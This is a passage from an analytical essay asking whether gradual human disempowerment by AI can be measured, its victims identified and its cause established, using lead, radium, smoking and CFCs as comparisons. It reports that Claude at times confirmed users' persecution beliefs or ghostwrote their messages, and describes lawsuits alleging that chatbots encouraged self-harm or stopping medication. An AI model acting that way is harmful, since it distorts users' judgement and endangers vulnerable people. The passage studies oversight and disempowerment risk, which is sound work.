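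A disempowerment index might work like the Metaculus index on democracy, which combines forecasts about specific events so that observers can later check whether the events happened. *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a commentary on the index, contrasts this with older democracy indices, which depend too heavily on expert opinion to convince a sceptic. A similar index of disempowerment would need events that sceptics and worried people both accepted in advance as signs of lost influence.

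### When income and influence move apart

Even carefully collected data can miss the harm if they track people's welfare and not their influence. For example, if an economy's yearly output rises from 100 to 400 while labour's share falls from 60% to 20%, labour's total income still rises from 60 to 80.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 400 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 20% |
| Labour income | 60 | 80 |
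| All other income | 40 | 320 |

If output quadruples while labour's share of it falls by two thirds, labour income rises by a third. A measure of welfare would then show an improvement, provided prices and the number of workers stay the same. But a measure of influence based on labour's share would show a severe loss. Workers can keep getting richer while their share keeps falling, as long as output grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks.

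Workers would feel the loss more easily if they had to bid for something that growth cannot make more plentiful, such as land. If the price of land quadrupled along with output while other prices stayed the same, the workers' 80 would buy only as much land as 20 did before, a third of what they could once afford. Relative disempowerment would then have begun to turn into absolute disempowerment, even though most goods were easier to afford than ever.

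Labour's share also does not show who receives the other 320. If workers receive most of it through pension funds, they may have lost wages but kept much of their economic influence. If a few shareholders receive it, power has become concentrated. If AI-run companies reinvest it with little say from any person, the result is closer to gradual disempowerment. Labour's share is 20% in all three cases, so researchers would also need to know who owns the companies and whether the owners can change what the companies do.

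### What AI companies measure

The largest direct study so far, *Who's in Charge?*, concerns individual conversations. Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Two of the study's four authors also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper.

The study defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who has satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered by that loss.

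The researchers could rarely see what users did after a conversation, so they mostly measured the conversation's potential to disempower them. The most common severe form, potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Problems were more frequent in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, people asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent what Claude wrote with few changes and came back for the next one. A few later expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me".

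Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users received a thumbs-up more often than average. In the feedback that users chose to submit, such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers are unsure why, but one possible reason is that the kind of people who give feedback changed. Unlike lead poisoning, this harm can come with good ratings from the people affected, so a company that judged its product by customer satisfaction could mistake it for a success.

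The study has a unit of measurement, and the direction of harm is clear because it defines disempowerment as bad for the user. However, no comparable figure exists for how often friends, horoscopes or self-help books distort people's judgement, and the study's data come from the company that makes the product.

More importantly, the study measures individuals rather than society. Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single conversations, and they assessed whether a person was empowered within their situation, whatever its constraints. By that standard, even a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his position and acts on his own values. A whole population could lose its influence over the economy and government and still score well, as long as people saw their situation clearly. The study describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what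 it measured.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is closer to a measure of influence within an institution. It estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads", though people still supervise the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February.

The index has a unit and a baseline, and it shows a rapid change. But it is unclear whether the change is harmful, because researchers who hand over a quarter of their projects might be losing control of the work or using the time to direct more of it. Anthropic also chose the definition of "leads", holds the records and, as it acknowledges, used its own models to make the ratings. If those models judge AI contributions generously, the figure is too high. If Anthropic replaces them with newer models, part of any later change might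 come from the new raters. Outsiders would need Anthropic's internal records to check the index, whereas an outside laboratory could have retested a blood sample.

Even an accurate figure would cover only one company and reveal little about hospitals, courts or farms. Still, companies may be the only ones that can collect some of this information now, so letting outsiders examine their records would be more useful than another index the companies calculate themselves.

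### Whether partial indicators would be enough

Sceptics can reply that regulators acted on lead long before they had good measurements. When the EPA prepared its first limits in the early 1970s, doctors associated lead poisoning mainly with old paint and with obvious illness at 60 to 80 micrograms or more. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, evidence of harm at lower levels was not well established. Some public health experts feared that a campaign against leaded petrol would divert attention and money from the paint problem.

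EPA issued the limits in 1973 anyway. An appeals court upheld them in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, recognising that agencies "unable to read the future" sometimes have to act with little evidence. The United States also banned most CFC spray cans years before anyone found the hole in the ozone layer. By the same reasoning, a falling labour share and a few worrying studies could be enough evidence to start correcting disempowerment.

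A society does not need a perfect index of a harm before it acts, but the early limits on lead in gasoline were fragile. EPA postponed its half-gram limit from 1979 to 1980, Congress gave small refiners partial relief until 1982, and EPA then considered relaxing the limit for everyone. Partial evidence was enough to start the correction, and the blood-lead survey helped keep it going when support weakened.

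Better measurement also made it easier to argue about cost. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) provided EPA's economic analysis for a further cut, and EPA lowered the limit to 0.10 grams that year. Schwartz (1994) wrote that putting a money value on the health benefits had "neutralized the cost issue", leaving mainly questions of timing. He was judging his own work, but he notes that the US housing department had little success in removing lead paint from homes, another expensive task. A similar analysis of disempowerment could easily favour the harm. In the example above, it would count the extra 300 of output as a benefit, but there is no agreed price for the lost influence.

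The early evidence on leaded petrol was also incomplete, but scientists knew that lead was poisonous and were unsure only how much harm the petrol was doing. A fall in labour's share of income, by contrast, could mean either lost influence or a welcome escape from work, so people who are not already worried may not find the figure alone convincing.

Timing could make this worse. The blood-lead survey took four years, while Anthropic's index went from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military systems may decline too subtly to be noticed before people have given up their authority. It suggests tracking the same systems over time, which would require a baseline from before the decline.

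A narrower measure might avoid some of these problems. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests testing whether human overseers rubber-stamp AI decisions by sending them examples they should reject. The share of bad decisions they approve would be a clear unit, and a higher share would plainly be worse. Outside inspectors could run the test and establish a baseline now, while many overseers still remember how to do the work themselves. One reader of the post objects that an overseer might spot an error and still fail to act, for example because they worry about legal liability. Inspectors could allow for that by checking both whether anyone noticed the problem and whether anyone stopped the decision. The test would still apply only where an institution still had a person checking the AI's work.

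## Whether the victims can be identified

A harm can be measurable and still have no visible victims. The public can see who is suffering only after the people affected realise that something has injured them and complain to someone who can respond.

### From injury to claim

Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divided this process into three steps:

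1. **Naming.** A person realises that an experience has injured them.
2. **Blaming.** The person holds someone else responsible and believes that something could be done about it.
3. **Claiming.** The person complains to whoever they blame and asks for a remedy.

Their main example is asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers who installed insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became a recognised disease, and grounds for compensation, only when workers took the first step and began to see their condition as a problem. A worker took the second step if he blamed his employer or the maker of the insulation, and the third if he asked them to pay. If they refused, stalled or offered less, the claim became a dispute.

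Most injuries never become disputes. According to Felstiner and colleagues, most of those that don't drop out early, because people don't notice the injury, don't blame anyone for it, or complain only to friends. People who blame themselves are especially unlikely to complain. Hammerslev's *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases* analysed 572 articles that use or cite this framework and found that the path from injury to dispute also depends heavily on the surrounding institutions and the other people who become involved.

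### The radium dial painters

Between 1917 and 1929, hundreds of young women in American factories painted watches and instruments with radium paint, which glowed in the dark. Many shaped their brushes to a point with their lips and swallowed some of the paint. Grace Fryer, who worked at a factory in Orange, New Jersey, noticed that her handkerchief glowed after she blew her nose. The women believed the paint was harmless, and they painted their nails and teeth with it to surprise their boyfriends (Kovarik and Neuzil, *Radium girls*, 1996).

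The injury took years to diagnose because it began with ordinary complaints such as an aching tooth or a sore foot. Later the women's bones broke, their jaws decayed and some developed tumours. Four workers from the factory died between 1922 and 1924, and according to HistoryNet their deaths were first attributed to phosphorus poisoning, mouth ulcers and syphilis. A city health official then asked the Consumers League, which campaigned for safe workplaces, to investigate. The league brought in statisticians and Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial disease. In the mid-1920s the pathologist Harrison Martland found high levels of radioactivity in living and dead painters, which gave the women a diagnosis.

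Their employer, the United States Radium Corporation, made it harder to establish blame. Cecil Drinker, a Harvard scientist, wrote a report on the factory for the company, which gave the state labour department a version with altered results. According to the encyclopedia article *Radium Girls*, Drinker published the original despite the threat of a lawsuit. The state's labour commissioner then ordered the company to adopt all the recommended safety measures, and the factory closed.

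In May 1927 Fryer and four other former painters sued for $250,000 each (Carter, 2018). New Jersey gave injured people only two years to sue, a limit poorly suited to a disease that appeared long after exposure. Elizabeth Hughes, who had worked at the National Bureau of Standards, measured radioactivity in the women's breath and testified in April 1928. The company then won a delay until September. Newspapers, which had been reporting that the women were dying, attacked the delay. The two sides settled on 4 June 1928 (Library of Congress, 2019). Each woman received $10,000, plus $600 a year and her medical costs.

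The settlement came about six years after the first deaths, even though the women had a single employer to blame and carried the evidence in their bodies. They also needed help at every step from people who were not victims, including a health official, scientists, lawyers and journalists.

### How much a named victim matters

The newspapers' role fits the identifiable victim effect, a popular idea in psychology that people do more for a specific victim than for a statistical one. The evidence for the effect is much weaker than its reputation suggests.

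Early research had trouble separating the effect of knowing who the victim was from the effect of knowing more about them. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, therefore gave no personal details. In a laboratory study, people were more willing to compensate others who lost money when the losers had already been drawn than when they had yet to be drawn. In a field study, people gave more to a charity that had already chosen which family to help than to one that was about to choose, although they didn't learn which family it was.

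In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) asked people to donate to fight hunger in Africa. People who read about one named girl gave about twice as much as people who read statistics about millions of people.

Later work found a much smaller effect. *The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05 between having an identified victim and the help people offered, so identification accounted for a quarter of one per cent of the variation in help. The effect was more reliable when, for example, people saw a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for needing help.

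Even 0.05 may be too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. The psychologist Gilad Feldman cites a reanalysis that allowed for this bias and estimated the correlation at 0.002, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.004. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) repeated the 2007 experiment with hypothetical donations and found that naming the victim explained 0.0% of the variation in donations, with an upper limit of 0.3%.

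The average effect is therefore tiny and may be zero. The replication might have missed an effect on real giving because its donations were hypothetical, but the reanalysis also suggests little or no average effect.

These experiments mostly measure what strangers give after reading a short text, but identifiable victims can help correction in other ways. The five dial painters had grounds to sue, their breath could be tested, and reporters could follow their case for months. Still, the ozone case showed that correction can happen without them.

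### Identifiable victims of AI

Some people who say AI has harmed them are as easy to identify as the dial painters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The suit accused the company of failing to prevent an inappropriate relationship between the boy and a chatbot, and of responding inadequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm (Duffy 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

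Other families and several states have since sued Character.AI or OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The table gives the latest reported status of the main cases as of early December 2026.

| Who sued | Defendant | Filed | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megan Garcia and the families in four other cases | Character.AI and Google | Garcia in October 2024 | Settlement agreed in January 2026 |
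| Parents of Adam Raine, 16 | OpenAI | August 2025 | OpenAI denies responsibility |
| Kentucky and Pennsylvania | Character.AI | January and May 2026 | Company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 |
| Eight state attorneys general | OpenAI | 14 October 2026 | Recently filed |
| Parents of Mathias Habib, 15 | OpenAI | October 2026 | Recently filed |
| Parents of Bowen Wan, 31 | OpenAI | 27 October 2026 | Recently filed |

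Each of the eight attorneys general sued in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at serious risk, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts five private complaints against the company in the same week. In November, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still finding out whether they could hold OpenAI legally responsible.

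In the Raine case, OpenAI attributed the boy's death partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT and pointed out that its terms forbid users from asking for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer answered that the boy had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*.

A family can have a lot of evidence and still not be sure of winning its case. Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to stop taking her epilepsy medicine without a doctor's approval. They have her chat records, an estimated date of death and a medical examiner's finding that she died of epilepsy. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* notes that the medical findings do not establish that ChatGPT caused her death.

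Writers and artists can point to a different kind of injury, because they can list the works that AI companies copied. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for downloading their books from pirate libraries. The payment covered the copying but gave the authors no say in how AI would change the market for writing.

Young workers in jobs exposed to AI are harder to identify individually. Employment studies can suggest that the group's job prospects are worsening, but an applicant who never gets an interview seldom knows whether AI was the reason. She may also blame her own CV, which makes her even less likely to complain.

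### A citizen who has lost influence

Gradual disempowerment would also affect people with no such injury. For example, a woman's town council might use AI to sort residents' letters, write replies and draft its plans. She would get faster and more helpful answers than before, and the buses would run on time. But the councillors would now read only summaries and nearly always approve the drafts, so her letters would no longer make any difference.

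She would struggle to name the injury. She has no diagnosis, and she could not say when her letters stopped mattering. Such dates can matter in court, where the dial painters nearly lost their case over a two-year limit on filing suit. She may not even feel injured, because she likes the new service, and Felstiner and colleagues count an experience as injurious only if the person who has it regards it as bad. Similarly, users of Claude gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked disempowering them. An outsider could still say that she had lost something, but only by applying a standard that she might reject.

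Even if she does notice, she has a grievance only if she also believes that someone is at fault. Felstiner and colleagues distinguish this from a complaint against nobody in particular, such as one about the weather or inflation. If every council buys similar software to save money, her loss will look a lot like inflation. She could ask her own council to go back to reading letters itself, but that would mean slower replies and perhaps higher taxes.

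Lost influence can still be grounds for a legal claim. Tennessee did not redraw its legislative districts between 1901 and the early 1960s, even as many people moved to the cities. A city resident's vote therefore counted for much less than a rural resident's. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962) the US Supreme Court allowed city voters to sue, and two years later it required states to give their districts roughly equal populations. Those voters had no diagnosis either, and their influence had shrunk over decades.

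But the Tennessee voters could count the people in each district, compare themselves with better-represented neighbours and sue the officials responsible for elections. If everyone in a town loses influence together, nobody can make that comparison with a neighbour. A law could partly make up for this, for example by requiring a councillor to read every objection to a building plan. If a councillor approved a plan without doing so, residents could identify who broke the law and when, and ask for a remedy.

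### Whether compensation would protect influence

Remedies for identifiable victims might also protect everyone else's influence. Companies that have to pay for the harm they cause have a reason to use AI more cautiously and to keep people in charge of it. Lawsuits can also uncover evidence that lawmakers then use. There is some precedent for wider benefits. *Radium Girls* reports major safety improvements across the industry after the painters sued, and these protected workers who had never gone to court.

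The lawsuits that Garcia and the other families settled with Character.AI and Google are a useful test because more followed from them than from most of the other cases. In autumn 2025, before the settlement, Character.AI said it would stop under-18s from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. The Los Angeles Times, in *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026), links the lawsuits to greater scrutiny from California lawmakers, who passed new chatbot safety laws in 2025. The terms of the settlement were not available when the parties announced it.

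This corrected a harm to children. A teenager who no longer relies on a chatbot for companionship may also have more control over his own life. The families had influence too, since their lawsuits helped to change the law, but they used courts, newspapers and elected politicians that were already available to them. The publicly known parts of the settlement did not give parents or users a say in what AI companies build, or restore any influence that people had lost over the economy, culture or the state.

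Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 did not give users more influence either. The company planned to sell itself under court supervision, or close the platform if it received no suitable offer. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that its privacy policy allows it to disclose users' chat transcripts as part of a sale, although users can delete their accounts. The lawsuits were not the only cause of the bankruptcy. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs.

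Some claims ask for more than money. Mathias Habib's parents want damages and also want OpenAI to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until someone independent has verified that it is safe, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). One person's claim can also encourage others to come forward. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago woman who won damages after police strip-searched her during a routine traffic stop. When she told her story on television, hundreds of women called the station with similar ones.

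Compensation can also take the place of the change that victims wanted. Courts usually award only money for unintentional injuries, so people who wanted a company to make a safer product may get a payment instead. Felstiner and colleagues suggest that something similar happened on a larger scale when American states introduced workers' compensation in the early twentieth century. These schemes paid injured workers, including, according to Illinois Issues' *The Radium Girls*, some of the dial painters in Illinois. But they may also have led workers to trust employers with their safety and give up their claims to control the workplace. A fund for people who lose their jobs to AI could similarly replace their wages while leaving them with no say over the work they used to do.

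## Whether the cause can be established

A lawsuit over a chatbot depends on what caused one person's death. To correct a harm across a whole society, researchers usually have to show that something causes harm in general. They did this for smoking without a randomised trial, in which chance decides who is exposed, since nobody could have ordered people to smoke for 30 years. A randomised trial of AI-driven disempowerment is also impossible, because it would require picking countries at random to hand their governments over to AI.

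### How researchers linked smoking to lung cancer

Among British men over 45, lung cancer increased sixfold between 1930 and 1945. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* recounts that some doctors attributed the increase to better diagnosis, while others suspected car exhaust. The pathologist Ernest Kennaway pointed to cigarettes, but according to *Medicine and the Public*, his work carried little weight because it relied on statistical correlations, which few people then accepted as an explanation of disease.

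A 1950 study by the doctor Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill compared hospital patients who had lung cancer with patients of the same sex and similar age who had other illnesses. Two of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men in the other group. There were therefore about 324 smokers for every non-smoker among the men with cancer and about 23 among the others, which gives an odds ratio of about 14. That figure was very uncertain because only two of the men with cancer were non-smokers.

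Patients who believed they had lung cancer might have exaggerated how much they smoked. Doll and Hill checked this by looking at patients whose doctors had wrongly suspected lung cancer. These patients had smoked about as much as the comparison group.

The second study avoided the problem of memory by recording smoking first and then waiting for deaths. Doll and Hill wrote to British doctors in 1951, and *Epidemiological science and cancer control* reports that they followed 40,701 of them. After ten years, the annual death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per 1,000 among male non-smokers, 0.57 among men who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day, and 1.39 among those who smoked 15 to 24. Among men who smoked more than that, it was 2.27, about 32 times the rate for non-smokers.

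When the US Surgeon General reported on smoking in 1964, his committee could draw on 25 case-control studies, which compared the smoking histories of people with and without lung cancer, and seven cohort studies, which followed smokers and non-smokers over time. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* gives a combined odds ratio of 5.43 for the case-control studies, though single studies ranged from 0.8 to 35.4. In the cohort studies, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers.

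The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that some people's genes might incline them both to smoke and to develop cancer. This rival explanation survived for years, partly because tobacco companies publicised it. Hill addressed a different possibility, that something else in smokers' surroundings or way of life caused the cancers. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* quotes his argument that any such feature would have to be so closely tied to smoking, and to how much people smoked, that it should be easy to detect.

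### Bradford Hill's viewpoints applied to AI

In a 1965 lecture, Hill listed nine "viewpoints" to consider before concluding that one thing causes another. He did not mean them as a checklist, though *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* criticizes many teachers for presenting them that way. He warned that none of them could "bring indisputable evidence for or against the cause-and-effect hypothesis" (quoted in *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity*).

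The viewpoints also suit questions about institutions. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* uses them to assess whether for-profit ownership leads to worse care, since nobody could randomly assign owners to nursing homes. The table applies them to the claim that AI adoption reduces citizens' influence over the state. One possible measure of that influence is how often residents' objections change a council's decision.

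| Viewpoint | Meaning | Evidence about AI and citizens' influence | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | The association is large | No agreed measure yet, but councils could record what objections change | Could exist |
| Consistency | Studies in different places and times agree | Would need several countries and kinds of agency | Could exist, after years of work |
| Specificity | The outcome goes with this exposure alone | Lobbying and the drawing of districts also affect influence | Unlikely at any time |
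| Temporality | The exposure comes before the outcome | Adoption dates are often on record, but earlier levels of influence seldom are | Could exist if someone records a baseline in time |
| Biological gradient | More exposure goes with more of the outcome | Agencies differ in how much work they give to AI | Could exist |
| Plausibility | A mechanism could explain the link | A state that needs people's work less has less reason to heed them | Exists, as an argument |
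| Coherence | The claim fits other known facts | Known facts do not rule it out, but few test it | Exists, but weak |
| Experiment | Changing the exposure changes the outcome | Single agencies could run trials; a whole society would have to give AI up | Could exist for small effects, only after the loss for large ones |
| Analogy | A similar cause has a similar effect | Some governments that live on oil revenue answer less to their citizens | Exists, but indirect |

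The existing evidence falls under plausibility, coherence and analogy. It gives a reason to investigate, but none of these categories requires anyone to have seen AI reduce a citizen's influence. The smoking research started with an observed association between smoking and disease, and no such association between AI and reduced influence has yet been shown.

A lack of specificity matters least, because the case against cigarettes did not fully meet that test either. Smoking causes many diseases besides lung cancer, and non-smokers sometimes get lung cancer.

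Temporality, meaning that the cause came before the effect, is harder to establish. A council that already ignored its residents' letters might be especially keen to have software answer them. A researcher studying councils later would find that those with more AI listened less, and could easily conclude that AI was the cause. Doll and Hill avoided this error by asking doctors about their smoking before the doctors fell ill. The equivalent here is to record how much influence citizens have before an agency adopts AI, because nobody can measure it afterwards.

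Experimental evidence would be the most convincing, but it could come too late. Doctors who gave up smoking later had lower death rates from lung cancer than those who continued. The same test on a society would require its government to withdraw AI so that researchers could see whether citizens regained their influence. If citizens had lost that influence permanently, they could no longer make the government do this.

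### Finding a comparison group

Smoking was so common in Britain that Doll and Hill had few non-smokers to compare smokers with. About 80% of British men smoked in 1950 (Kinlen, 2005, *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*). Doll (1953), in *Mortality from Lung Cancer among Non-smokers*, noted that if a single cigarette made someone a smoker, there would probably be no male non-smokers in England. He and Hill therefore counted people as non-smokers if they had never smoked as much as one cigarette a day for as long as a year.

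The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose wrote in 1985 that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Because everyone would smoke the same amount, differences in who fell ill would reflect genes rather than smoking.

If nearly every agency and firm used AI, researchers would likewise have no unexposed group, though they could still compare heavy users with light ones, as Doll and Hill did. For now, adoption is uneven enough to provide an unexposed group. Some countries, sectors and agencies are years ahead of others, and researchers can compare how each group changes over time.

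Suppose that residents' objections change 20% of planning decisions in each of two groups of towns. One group starts using AI to summarise objections, and its figure falls to 12%. The other group does not use AI, and its figure falls to 17% over the same years. Something other than the towns' own use of AI probably lowered both figures by three percentage points, so AI would account for the other five points of the first group's fall. This holds only if the two figures would have changed by the same amount without AI.

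Towns that adopt AI early may already differ from the towns they are compared with. They may be short of money, or their officials may already care less about objections. Official records also miss employees who use chatbots without telling anyone, so some towns in the comparison group would be using AI too.

Another problem is that AI may affect towns that don't use it. Doll pointed out that non-smokers breathe other people's smoke, but this exposed them to far less of it than smoking did. With AI, most of the exposure could be indirect. If a national government came to rely less on taxes from people's work, residents of every town could lose influence over it, and a comparison between towns would not show that loss. A comparison between countries would, but there are fewer than 200 countries, and they differ in wealth, laws and much else.

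### What the employment studies show

Economists still disagree about whether AI is making it harder for young people to find work, even though they have monthly records of millions of jobs, and jobs are far easier to count than influence.

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the American payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. The paper ranks occupations by how far AI language models could do their tasks and divides them into fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in the most exposed jobs at the start, there were about 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had grown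 as fast as the rest.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no widespread loss of jobs. Firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. The declines were also concentrated in occupations where people use AI more to do tasks for them than to help them do the tasks, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless call their findings descriptive, not causal. One difficulty is separating the effect of AI from differences in education. Young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but the gap halved to nine points when the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation. The payroll records are not enough to determine which figure is closer to AI's effect. If the pandemic damaged students' education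 and made employers wary of recent graduates, the smaller figure is closer. But if AI is good at what people learn at college, allowing for education removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for.

The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT was released. Occupations exposed to AI had also done unusually well early in the pandemic, so some of their later decline was a return to normal. But by ChatGPT's release in November 2022, they were roughly back at their earlier position relative to other occupations, and they continued to fall for more than three years.

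The decline is also steeper in the ADP payroll records than in the country as a whole. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths grew by 13.2 points in the ADP data but by only 2.2 points in a large government survey, too little to distinguish from no change.

Lambert and Schindler (2026) offer a different explanation in *The Broken Ladder*. Remote work makes new employees harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms may prefer people who already know the job. Remote work spread at about the same time as AI and in much the same occupations. Occupations' exposure to AI and to remote work had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of occupations were identical.

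Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Analysed separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in junior workers' share of new hires. When both were analysed together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They do not rule out large effects of AI on work, since their data end in 2025 and cover only the balance between junior and senior staff.

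Brynjolfsson and colleagues then applied the same measure of remote work to their own data, and their estimate fell only from 18 points to 15. They also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that exposure to AI predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They suspect the disagreement comes from the different data, because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls.

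In a third study, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a US government survey to examine unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 from June to August 2026. The unemployment rate was 7.3%, within the range of 6.3% to 7.8% for the previous four summers, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). It had not risen significantly compared with the rate for older graduates or for young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change that result. Fairlie and Wu warn that later graduates could be more affected if firms use AI more.

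These results conflict less than they appear to. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is still employed, so jobs in exposed occupations can disappear without raising unemployment. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Orr, Tucker and Warren, fits this account. The employment rate of new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI was five percentage points lower at first, and their earnings were 13% lower, partly because they moved to lower-paying sectors.

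There is fairly strong evidence that young people are doing worse in occupations exposed to AI, but how much of this AI has caused is unsettled. It would probably be harder to establish whether AI had caused a loss of influence. An agency that adopts AI may also be cutting staff, moving services online and closing local offices, and any of these could reduce citizens' influence. Researchers would have to separate these causes without records of influence comparable to payroll data.

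### Who is responsible for many small decisions

Whether AI reduces people's influence and who is responsible if it does are separate questions, but debates about AI often mix them. A harm can be real without a culprit, and blaming an AI company for a harm does not prove that its product caused it.

Courts have sometimes accepted that the cause of a harm was known even though nobody could trace it to a particular culprit. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), British workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell whose asbestos had started the disease. The House of Lords held the employers liable anyway, because each had materially increased the risk.

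Those employers had all been negligent, but a gradual loss of influence could result from decisions that were each reasonable. In the earlier example of a council that lets AI handle its letters, the software company sold what the council asked for, officials wanted to answer residents faster, councillors had more letters than they could read, and voters preferred lower taxes. Each could also say, probably correctly, that refusing to take part would have made almost no difference to citizens' influence across the country.

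The economist Alfred Kahn called this pattern "the tyranny of small decisions" in 1966. His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. Travellers usually drove or flew and took the train mainly in bad weather, so the railway lost money and closed. No traveller had chosen to be without a train in a snowstorm, and some might have paid to keep the service if asked.

Blaming each traveller would have been pointless, but a town could have voted to subsidise the line. Governments likewise limited CFC production without deciding which owner of a spray can had damaged the ozone layer. A rule that binds everyone can correct a harm without settling who was at fault, and this would also be true of the rule suggested earlier, that a councillor must read every objection to a building plan. Lawmakers would still need some reason to think that AI summaries were weakening citizens' influence.

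### How much evidence regulators needed

Regulators acted on leaded petrol and CFCs before the evidence was complete, and a sceptic could fairly expect them to do the same with AI. Those cases and smoking suggest what regulators needed in order to act without proof.

Many studies found a very strong association between smoking and cancer, although nobody knew exactly how smoke made a cell cancerous. Regulators first acted on CFCs and lead when the mechanism was clearer than the harm. Chemists could reproduce the reaction between chlorine and ozone in a laboratory, and instruments had detected CFCs in the air around the world. Lead was a known poison, and petrol was plainly spreading it.

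In each case, either the observed harm or the mechanism was well established. Neither is well established yet for AI and citizens' influence. Researchers have not measured an association between the two, and the proposed mechanism is an argument about how governments behave, which nobody can test in a laboratory as chemists tested chlorine's reactions.

Hill thought the evidence required should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. In the 1965 lecture he said that slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, since little harm would follow if the suspicion was wrong. Fair evidence might justify replacing an oil that probably caused cancer in a workplace. He wanted very strong evidence before anyone made people give up cigarettes or burn a fuel they disliked in their homes.

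By that standard, the present evidence is too weak to justify keeping AI out of government altogether, because that would deprive people of useful services. It could justify milder measures that a government can easily reverse, such as introducing AI in stages and drawing lots to decide which agencies go first. The agencies still waiting would serve as the comparison group and would have time to record how much influence citizens had before the change.

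## Whether a substitute exists

Weak evidence can more easily justify a measure that requires people to give up little, and they often give up less when a substitute exists. When the United States banned most CFC spray cans, people could still buy deodorant without CFCs. Government measures to limit the loss of human influence to AI would likewise be easier to justify if people could protect their influence and still get most of what AI offers.

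### How producers replaced CFCs

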